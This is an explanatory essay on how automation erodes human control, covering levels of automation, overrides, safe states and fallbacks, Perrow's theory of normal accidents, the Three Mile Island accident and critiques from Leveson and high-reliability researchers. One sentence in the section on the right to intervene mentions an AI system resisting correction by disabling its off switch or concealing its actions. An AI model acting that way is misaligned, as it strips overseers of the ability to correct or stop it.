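# Losing human control through automation: normal accidents, automation surprise and actions that cannot be undone

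## What is handed over when a task is automated

Automation moves a task, or part of one, from a person to a machine, but someone usually keeps a way to step in, such as a brake pedal, a stop button or the power to refuse a payment. People lose control through automation when these means still exist but no longer work in practice, because the operator notices too late, misreads what is happening, has lost the skill to take over, or acts after the damage can no longer be undone. Sociologists who study disasters, psychologists who study pilots and plant operators, and engineers who design control systems have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly without AI in mind.

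### Cruise control

Cruise control in a car is a familiar example of handing over part of a task. The driver sets a speed and lifts a foot off the accelerator. A controller then measures the car's speed, compares it with the chosen one and adjusts the throttle to close the difference. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the car in front and slows down to keep a gap. The machine has taken over some sensing (speed and distance), some deciding (faster or slower) and some acting (throttle and brakes). The driver still does all the steering, sets the goals, monitors the drive and steps in when something goes wrong.

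Engineers describe this handover in terms of a control loop. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, lists the loop's parts as a desired state, a means of adjusting the system towards it, and feedback that compares the actual state with the desired one to allow further correction. A person who drives by hand is part of the loop. With cruise control on, the driver is outside the loop that governs speed and becomes, in Norman's terms, a supervisor rather than a controller.

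*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, divides driving between driver and machine in finer detail. It excludes the choice of destination and route from the driving task, so even a fully automated car gets its goals from someone else. Adaptive cruise control counts as the lowest level of driving automation, but conventional cruise control does not count because it does not respond to outside events. A driver using adaptive cruise control has to watch both the road and the system without waiting for an alert, and has to brake if, for example, the car fails to keep its distance in a curve. SAE International calls this supervising, which includes responding as well as monitoring.

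The same document defines a person's role as what they are expected to do under the system's design, regardless of what they do in practice. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. A designer can therefore assign someone the duty to watch without any assurance that the person will do so.

Automating a task can also remove the feedback that a person doing it would have given. Norman asks the reader to imagine an airline captain who hands the controls to either the autopilot or the first officer. The two cases look alike to the captain, who is no longer flying in either. But a first officer who had to correct the aircraft more and more would probably mention it. The autopilots Norman discusses made the same corrections without reporting them, and the crew might notice only by chance. He concludes that the problem is the lack of feedback,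 not automation itself. If he is right, how much control a person gives up depends on what the machine reports back as well as on what it does.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

In supervisory control, a machine does the task by running its own control loop, while a person programs it from time to time and receives information about its progress. The person's work includes setting goals, planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing trouble, intervening, and learning from the result. The term comes from management, where a supervisor gives instructions to staff, reads their reports and changes the plan.

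Much of the early thinking came from undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot able to do one-off jobs alone. It was more practical to have a computer handle short, well-defined parts of a job while a person on the surface kept the planning and the larger decisions. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels for how much to give the computer.

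The scale is best known in the slightly reworded form from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Proposes one option |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if the person approves |
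| 6 | Carries out its proposal unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

At level 2, software that checks bank payments for fraud lists what a clerk could do about a suspicious payment (release it, hold it, ring the customer or block it), and the clerk chooses. At level 5, the software selects one action, such as blocking the payment, and carries it out if the clerk agrees. At level 9, it blocks payments without asking and tells the clerk only about those its rules flag.

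The clerk loses more control at some steps between levels than at others. At level 5, nothing happens without the clerk's approval, so everything waits while the clerk is at lunch. At level 6, everything goes through during the same absence. At level 7, the clerk can no longer prevent a mistake and can only try to repair it.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also split the single scale into four, because a machine can do a great deal of one kind of work and very little of another. Their four functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, which is the division into sensing, deciding and acting with analysis as a separate step. Each function has its own level. The bank's software might gather every transaction and compute every risk score without human help (high), propose a response that takes effect only if the clerk approves it (middle),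 and leave the clerk to ring the customer unaided (low). Rating the functions separately shows that the clerk knows nothing about the payment except what the software has gathered and scored. The approval is therefore a less independent check than it seems on the single scale, where the clerk appears to be firmly in charge because no payment is blocked without a click.

The two papers treat automation as a matter of degree. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, by contrast defines it as a device's "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human formerly carried out. Parasuraman and colleagues also count functions that a machine performs only in part, and ones that a person could have performed but never did. Their broader definition is more useful for questions of control, since many of the difficulties arise where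 person and machine share a task. It also fits their warning that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

Cars have a separate scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, which sorts systems by the human's role. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2, where the system both steers and controls speed, as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must be available to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 the person is a passenger.

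Level 3 is unusual because the user does not have to monitor anything but must still take over when the system asks. SAE International requires only that the user be receptive to the request, as a person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then the user is expected to drive. Above Level 3, designers may leave out human takeover entirely, and SAE International notes that they may do so to reduce the risk of a crash, which means that even by its account more human control is not always safer.

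Researchers dispute how well such scales predict what people do. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague David Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained, artificial experiments. The scales are better at describing who has authority to do what. A level can specify that the clerk may veto a payment within ten minutes, but no level specifies whether the clerk could judge the payment in that time.

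### Veto, stop and takeover

An override is any human intervention that prevails over the machine. It can be a veto, a stop or a takeover, and the three make very different demands on the person.

A veto stops an action before it begins. The clerk exercises one by withholding approval at level 5 or by objecting in time at level 6. To do so, the clerk needs advance notice and enough information to judge the proposal, but doesn't need to know how to do the machine's work.

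A stop halts an action already under way. SAE International describes a parking system that the driver operates from outside the car by holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver only has to let go of the button to stop the car, without steering around the dog or working out why the system failed to react to it.

In a takeover, a person does the task in place of the machine. SAE International's example is a Level 3 car that comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and asks its user to drive around it. The user needs to know where the car is and what surrounds it, and needs to be able to drive. The controls can also make a takeover harder. When engineers at MIT built a computer-assisted mechanical arm in the late 1970s, the operator could freeze it with a stop button or take control by pulling on a hand-held master arm. By then the computer had usually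 moved the mechanical arm, so its position no longer matched that of the operator's hand, and someone had to resolve the mismatch before manual work could continue. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why takeovers are hard for people.

In practice the categories can overlap. A driver who presses the brake pedal switches off cruise control and immediately becomes responsible for the car's speed, because the car is still moving.

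### Fallback and safe state

What happens after an override depends heavily on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without causing harm. A conveyor belt in a parcel depot has one, because when a worker presses the stop button, the parcels stay where they are and the depot loses an hour's work. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so if the autopilot is switched off, somebody or something else has to fly the aircraft until it is on the ground. Bainbridge gives this as an example of a process that operators must stabilise because they cannot shut it down.

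Cars fall in between. SAE International's nearest term is "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk can remain, since a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger and endangers others. A Level 4 system may be able to leave the traffic before it stops. Some Level 3 systems can do this too, but only where there is a clear shoulder. The same car, with the same software, may therefore have a good safe state at one kilometre and a poor one at the next. The conveyor belt's safe state also depends on its surroundings, since stopping a belt that carried bread through an oven would leave the bread to burn.

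Where there is no safe state, safety depends on the fallback, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures that can do the task if the automation is off. (SAE International uses the word more narrowly, for the response itself, whether a person or the system makes it.) A car's fallback is a competent, awake driver and a working steering wheel and pedals. The bank's is enough clerks who know how to check payments by hand, and records they can read without the software. The parcel depot needs a fallback only to keep parcels moving, whereas an airliner needs one to land without killing its passengers.

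A fallback can also disappear without any change in anyone's formal powers. If the bank lets its clerks go, the director can still order the software turned off, but no one is left to check the payments.

### The right to intervene and the ability to do so

Laws, manuals and job descriptions give people the right to intervene in automated tasks. A pilot may disconnect the autopilot, for example, and a clerk may refuse a payment. But people with this formal right are not always able to use it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised an early version of this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was troubled by machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. Speed, irreversibility and missing information are distinct obstacles, and one may be present without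 the others. For instance, an operator may be unable to tell what a slow process is doing, or may understand a fast one but have no time to act.

The gap between an operator's right to intervene and their ability to do so also affects who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that after a failure in a complex automated system, responsibility tends to land on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The evidence is a few well-known accidents and how officials and the press described them. These cases show that people can misjudge how much control an operator had, but not how often they do. They also suggest one reason organisations might keep a human override that does not work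 well, since a person with a formal right to intervene can be held responsible.

People can lose control through the structure of a system even when the machine carries out every command. The autopilot disconnects at the first touch of the button, but leaves the aircraft to a pilot who does not know what state it is in. The fraud software stops when ordered to, but the order comes an hour after the wrong payments have gone out. Writers on AI safety also discuss a different danger, a system that resists correction, for instance by disabling its off switch or concealing what it is doing, because a shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal.

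One way to distinguish loss of control through automation from a machine's resistance to correction is to imagine that the machine had obeyed every command immediately. If the operator would still have failed to prevent the harm, the cause was timing, information, skill or the lack of a fallback, and a better-protected off switch would not have helped. If obedience would have prevented the harm, the cause was whatever kept the command from taking effect, which may be resistance but may just as well be a broken cable. The two dangers can also occur together, since a machine could resist correction more easily if its operators were already slow to notice problems and out of practice.

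## What makes an accident normal in Perrow's sense

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, explained how operators can keep all their formal powers and still lose control of a plant. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of an analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that some systems are built in such a way that small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful people are. He called this a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he meant inevitable, not frequent.

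Perrow begins with an everyday example, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells, of someone trying to get to an interview. The coffee pot breaks, and the car keys are out of reach behind a locked door. A neighbour's car could have helped, but its generator has failed, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each problem is trivial and has a backup, but the backups fail on the same morning. Perrow says that no single failure caused the person to miss the interview.

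### Interactive complexity

Most interactions in any system happen in a sequence that designers planned and operators can follow. Perrow calls these interactions linear. Some unplanned events are almost as easy to understand. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the operator knows at once what will follow. Complex interactions are either unintended or intended but rarely encountered by operators, and people cannot see or understand them in time. A system's interactive complexity is the degree to which it contains such interactions.

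The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* describes a tanker accident that shows how such an interaction can arise. The *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine were close together but not connected in the ship's design, and the crew had no way of knowing that a slight jolt had opened a path between them.

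In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, Perrow lists the characteristics of complex and linear systems in pairs, paraphrased below.

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| One component serves several others, so its failure disables them all (a "common-mode" connection) | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems are interconnected | Subsystems are separate |
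| Substitutes are hard to find | Substitutes are easy to find |
| There are many feedback loops | There are few feedback loops |
| Controls have several functions and affect one another | Each control has one function |
| Operators infer conditions from indirect readings | Operators observe conditions directly |
| People understand some of the processes poorly | People understand the processes well |

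Complexity in this sense differs from technical sophistication. Building fighter aircraft is very difficult but largely linear, whereas Perrow counts a university as complex. The difference between systems can also be small. According to Piccard's (2011) chapter-by-chapter summary of *Normal Accidents*, perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in the systems most prone to system accidents, rather than 99 per cent.

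### Tight coupling

Interacting failures do little harm if people have time to work out what is wrong. Perrow's other condition is therefore tight coupling, which means there is no slack between parts.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps follow a fixed order | People can change the order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
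| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | Some of each can go to waste without much cost |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | People can find some that nobody planned |
| Substitutes are limited to the planned ones | Unplanned substitutes turn up |

The last two rows matter most for human intervention. In a loosely coupled system, people who meet an unforeseen problem can often improvise. In a tightly coupled one, they depend largely on safety equipment already installed, and designers can install it only for problems they have thought of. Perrow acknowledges that improvisation is still possible. At Three Mile Island, engineers kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

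### How a system accident differs from a component failure

Perrow classifies failures by how far the damage spreads. He divides a plant into parts (such as a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the cooling circuit that includes the steam generator) and the plant as a whole. He calls damage an incident if it stays within a part or unit, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole plant.

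Every accident starts with the failure of a part, but accidents differ in how that failure is connected to the ones that follow. In a component-failure accident, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". The number of failures does not determine the type. If a plant lost a dozen components in an order its designers had foreseen, that would still be a component-failure accident. Two failures would be enough for a system accident if designers and trained operators had not foreseen, and could not understand, how the failures would affect each other.

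System accidents are uncommon by this test, even in nuclear power. When Perrow wrote, operators of American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety events a year. According to Piccard, Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these reports described accidents and that 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents. That would be 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them unknown to the public because they hurt nobody outside the plant.

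### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, heated water in a closed loop of pipes, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The hot water passed through two steam generators, where it heated a separate loop of water (the feedwater), which turned to steam and drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally about half full of water with steam above it, controlled the pressure in the reactor's loop. This account relies on the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979).

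At 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked a purification system's valves, as it had at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor's own water grew hotter and expanded because there was less and less feedwater to take its heat. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let some of the reactor's water out. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6 per cent as much heat as fission had been producing.

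Three emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost feedwater. An operator saw them running but did not notice that a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines was blocking the water. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes passed before someone discovered the closed valves and opened them.

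Meanwhile the pressure had dropped, and the relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The indicator in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the water in the reactor's cooling system escaped through this valve and a drain line.

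About two minutes into the accident, two large emergency pumps came on automatically and began to force roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's loop. This was the right response to a leak, but the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for such an instrument. Staff assumed that if the pressurizer held enough water, enough water covered the core too.

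The operators' training had also taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control and the system might be damaged. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one down and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. He told the Kemeny Commission that the rising level had convinced him too much water was being injected. Soon afterwards, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the system as a whole was running out of water.

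An hour into the accident, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage and turned them off. Water no longer covered the top of the core, which overheated. At 6:22 the crew closed a backup valve behind the one that had stuck, which ended the leak. Investigators later found that about half the core had melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC reports negligible effects on physical health.

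#### Which facts show complexity and which show coupling

The misleading indicator and the pressurizer level are examples of complexity, since operators had to infer something important from a reading of something else. Another is the fault that probably began the accident, in which a water leak disabled equipment that ran on air. More than 100 alarms went off early on, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

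Tight coupling explains why the confusion did so much damage. The crew could not switch off the heat left in the core or pause the plant to think. The reactor needed water continuously, and they could supply it only by the means the designers had provided.

An earlier event at another plant, Davis-Besse, helps show the contribution of coupling. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. But the plant was running at only 9 per cent power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors for both plants, wrote afterwards that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. The comparison is imperfect because the crew at Davis-Besse also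 stopped the leak much sooner, but it suggests that much the same failures and misunderstanding can be harmless where there is more slack.

#### An override that made things worse

When the operators cut back the emergency pumps, they overrode an automatic system, and the override took effect at once. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if they had left the pumps alone. The operators had the authority to intervene and a control that worked, but they were wrong about the state of the reactor, so a more powerful override would not have helped.

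The crew still needed to intervene, since no automatic device had closed the backup valve and they had to do it themselves. Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident. The Kemeny Commission left open whose idea it was. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested it, and at another that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

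#### Where Perrow and the inquiry differ

Perrow's account rests on four failures that would each have been easy to handle alone: the loss of feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. The inquiry confirmed all four, but found that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, except to distract the operators from the leak. So at least one of the four failures interacted with the others mainly by diverting the crew's attention.

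Perrow and the Kemeny Commission disagreed more about how much the operators could have known. Perrow thought the accident was incomprehensible while it was happening, and that the right action looks obvious only in hindsight. The Commission thought that falling pressure and a constant temperature should have clearly alerted the crew to a loss of coolant. It blamed the failure to notice on poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to pass on the lessons of earlier events. Given those deficiencies, the Commission was convinced that an accident like this one "was eventually inevitable". Perrow used almost the same words, but he meant that an accident would have happened eventually even if the company had corrected its faults.

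### The grid

Perrow combines his two variables in a chart with four cells. Interactions run from linear to complex, and coupling runs from loose to tight.

A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, as Three Mile Island illustrates. Perrow puts chemical plants in the same category. They often use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can disrupt both.

A dam is linear but tightly coupled. If a component fails, engineers can understand what is happening, but they may be unable to correct it and cannot keep the failure from spreading to other components. A dam failure can therefore kill thousands of people without being a system accident.

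Universities are complex but loosely coupled. Their parts affect one another in unplanned ways, and Perrow notes that people there value this. These interactions do little harm because another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision.

The assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A fault in the middle of the line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and a manufacturer can usually store half-finished goods, buy a missing part or discard a faulty product. This is the least certain of the four classifications, because a line with no stock between stations stops soon after any one station stops, and Piccard uses an assembly line to illustrate tight coupling.

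Perrow treats both variables as matters of degree, and a system can move across the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow routes with rules for spacing. He also limits the theory to single systems. Some computers mishandled the date when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, although extensive repairs beforehand had helped.

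### The organisational dilemma

Complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding an unexpected combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to investigate and to depart from the rules. A tightly coupled system needs central command because events move quickly and in a fixed order, only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, and a local departure from procedure can have immediate effects elsewhere.

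Three of the cells are fairly easy to manage. A dam can be run centrally, a university can leave its departments alone, and an assembly line could work either way. A nuclear plant needs centralised and decentralised control at once, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both. He found that managers of risky systems usually favoured centralisation, partly because they preferred to keep power. The only remedy he saw was to redesign the systems, which would make them considerably less efficient.

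Three Mile Island only partly fits this argument. The operators followed what their superiors had taught them about the pressurizer, but the lesson was wrong for their situation, which counts against central rules. However, a different central rule, to leave the emergency injection running, would have saved the core. Engineers had recommended clear instructions of this kind more than a year earlier.

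### Which technologies to give up

Perrow bases his policy proposals on more than complexity and coupling. He also weighs each technology's potential for catastrophe, from either kind of accident, against the cost of the alternatives, and sorts technologies into three groups.

- **Abandon:** nuclear weapons and nuclear power, where he judged the possible harm to be enormous and the alternatives affordable.
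- **Restrict:** some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA, which society would find harder to do without or whose benefits justify some risk.
- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic, where the potential for catastrophe is lower, the alternatives cost more, or both.

Chemical plants are in the same cell of the grid as nuclear plants but in a different group here, because Perrow expected their accidents to kill hundreds at most, rather than thousands or millions. He also gave particular weight to bystanders and future generations, who bear a risk they did not accept, often without any benefit.

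These judgments are much rougher than the definitions. Perrow called the weighing "impressionistic", and a reviewer in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) found his treatment of the economic consequences vague and superficial. His case for abandoning nuclear power also depends on his claim that better management cannot prevent system accidents, and other scholars of organisations dispute that claim. He later allowed that engineers might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable, and he proposed smaller plants, sites farther from cities, and looser coupling, for example by no longer storing spent fuel on top of reactors.

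### A hard case: the Fermi reactor

An accident at the Fermi reactor, near Detroit, is a test case for the definition. The plant used liquid sodium as a coolant and was complex and tightly coupled. Its builders had added pieces of zirconium sheet metal at the insistence of a safety committee, and these did not appear on the blueprints. The flow of sodium tore one piece loose and carried it along until it blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel overheated and melted.

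Perrow classifies this as a component-failure accident, although it resembles a system accident in many ways. A safety device caused it, nobody could see what was happening, and the operators had no clear procedure to follow. Some later analyses blamed the operators anyway, though a quicker shutdown might have done more damage by cooling the reactor too suddenly. Perrow classifies it as he does because one part came loose, and what followed was the ordinary result of blocking a reactor's coolant. A plant's place on the grid therefore indicates how exposed it is to system accidents, but each accident must still be examined individually.

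The case also shows a weakness in the criterion, which depends on what people anticipated without specifying which people. If foresight by anyone is enough to rule out a system accident, Three Mile Island might not qualify as one. Besides the Babcock & Wilcox engineer, an engineer at another utility had analysed the combination of a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident, and an NRC official had warned in January 1978 that operators might respond to it wrongly. Perrow has to mean the people who designed and ran the plant, and none of these warnings had reached the crew. But whether a warning reaches the people who need it depends on how well organisations communicate, so an accident could count as a system accident partly because of a failure that management could have fixed.

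Perrow writes that four disasters after his book were not truly system accidents: the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He attributes them to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers.

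## Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow reaches the conclusion that complex, tightly coupled systems will inevitably have system accidents in five steps.

1. Parts fail. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all be at fault, because nothing that people build or run is perfect.
2. In a complex system, some failures will combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
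3. Tight coupling lets the combined failures spread before anyone can work out how to stop them.
4. Extra safeguards do not solve the problem, because they make the system more complex.
5. Over a long enough run, therefore, a system accident will happen.

Engineers and other sociologists have objected to almost every step of the argument. Part of the disagreement comes from people using "inevitable" for three different claims.

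### What "inevitable" can mean

Calling an accident inevitable can mean that it is certain to happen eventually, that it is likely to happen within the system's working life, or that no design could prevent it. The first can be true without the second. If the chance of an accident is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year, this is about 0.4 per cent over 40 years and more than 99.99 per cent over 100,000 years. An accident at this plant is therefore certain in the long run but unlikely in the lifetime of anyone who works there. Across an industry of 400 such plants, each running independently for 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 80 per cent.

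Even the eventual certainty of an accident depends on the yearly risk not shrinking towards zero. If engineers could halve this plant's risk every year, the chance of its ever having a system accident would stay below 1 in 5,000, however long it ran. Halving the risk every year is optimistic, but Perrow himself writes that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. For instance, the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

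Perrow argues that better management and training cannot make a system safe while its design stays the same. He does not claim that no design could prevent such accidents, and his own remedy is redesign. A summary of *Normal Accidents* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality blurs these two claims when it describes a major accident as "almost inevitable" and increasingly probable "regardless of steps taken to increase safety".

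Even an inevitable accident may not be a catastrophe. After the gas leak at Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None killed that many people, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind conditions, people living nearby and a lack of warning. Perrow suggests that those in power may keep building risky systems partly because accidents rarely kill thousands of people at once.

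### Failures that nobody foresees

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies the safety of software and aerospace systems, argues that accidents can happen without any part failing. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software followed its specification and treated the signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all worked as designed, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

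This objection makes Perrow's conclusion more worrying, because perfect components would not have saved the lander. It also changes the remedy, because an organisation that concentrates on making each part reliable may miss a design error in how the parts work together.

The claim about unforeseen combinations is easier to dispute. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipowner can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. One defence can cover a whole class of accidents, including those with unforeseen causes. Engineers can also search for combinations methodically. In a hazard and operability study, a team imagines everything that might go wrong in a plant and works out how to prevent it. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) reports that Exxon had done such studies for only some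 of the risks at its Longford gas plant in Australia, so the accident there, which followed from a skipped study, is poor evidence that foresight is impossible.

Perrow's side can reply that a general defence works only if people leave it alone, and people who misread the situation may interfere with it. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island protected against almost any leak, whatever its cause, but the operators cut them back.

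### Whether designers can choose looser coupling

Perrow classifies whole industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, by complexity and coupling, as though the industry determined both. Leveson and colleagues answer that engineers usually control how complex and how tightly coupled a design is. The nuclear reaction may leave little slack, but the plants built around it can differ a great deal. They suspect Perrow was misled by looking at plants in the United States, where the authorities had historically mandated one basic design. Spacecraft, which Perrow classifies as complex and tightly coupled, often have conservative, loosely coupled designs.

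Perrow accepts much of this. He mentions reports that Canadian reactors are safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. The American design came from the nuclear navy, where reactors were smaller and did not have to produce large amounts of power continuously. Utilities enlarged it to save money. Leveson and colleagues agree that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Both sides therefore think engineers could make many systems safer by giving up some performance. They differ on how much, and Perrow is more doubtful that companies and governments would accept the loss.

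### Whether safeguards make matters worse

The argument that such accidents are inevitable depends heavily on the claim that safeguards add complexity. If some safeguards reduce risk without adding complexity, engineers could keep making a system safer instead of replacing one danger with another.

Perrow's best evidence concerns redundancy, the use of duplicate parts so that one can take over if another fails. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its computer-based control system, plus software to manage the redundancy and protect against errors in the control software. All the software problems found in the tests came from the redundancy management software. The much simpler control software worked perfectly. The case shows that a safeguard can introduce more faults than it removes,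 though it does not establish how often this happens.

Redundancy can also mislead the people who rely on it. The rocket joints of the space shuttle *Challenger* had primary and secondary rubber seals, called O-rings. Officials approved a launch in cold weather partly because they expected the secondary seal to hold if the primary one failed. But the primary seal's failure led the secondary one to fail too, so the backup was not independent.

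Researchers who studied unusually safe organisations viewed redundancy more favourably. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Leveson and colleagues explain the disagreement by the kind of fault involved. Redundancy helps against random, independent failures, such as one sailor misreading a number, especially in loosely coupled systems. It does not help when the duplicates share a design error, and it may add new interactions.

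Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's conclusion does not follow even if he is right about redundancy, because engineers have other methods. A manufacturer can replace a toxic material with a harmless one, which removes both the hazard and the equipment needed to contain it. Plugs shaped to fit only the correct socket prevent wiring mistakes without giving operators anything more to monitor. They say that methods that eliminate or reduce hazards are usually both cheaper and more effective than redundancy. These examples refute the claim that every safeguard adds complexity, but they do not show whether such methods are sufficient for a system like a large reactor, where the material that makes it useful is also the hazard.

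### The case for high reliability

Perrow's critics in sociology and political science studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin examined an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Their work, which Karl Weick and others later extended, became known as high-reliability theory.

Aircraft carriers are the strongest case for high-reliability theory. Aircraft take off from and land on a short, moving deck, among fuelled aircraft and live weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months and that half the officers left each year. Many of the sailors were about 20 years old. Perrow's theory, like most theories of management, would have predicted that these operations would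 go badly.

After considerable time on board, the researchers concluded that a carrier works as a huge school. All but the most junior people were teaching someone while learning their own jobs. Experienced petty officers moved between similar ships and took their knowledge with them. The constant turnover helped prevent complacency because newcomers questioned old routines. The Navy was also slow to replace methods that worked. Operators with sophisticated radar still logged data in grease pencil, and sailors set and checked the indicators for the landing cables by hand.

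The carriers also seemed to have solved Perrow's organisational dilemma of needing central and local control at once, by switching quickly between the two. They had a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people worked more like colleagues. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often praised one who was right.

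To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation period, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They succeeded, but Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This evidence comes from one ship and relies on the observers' own assessment, but it suggests that the good record depended on continuous effort.

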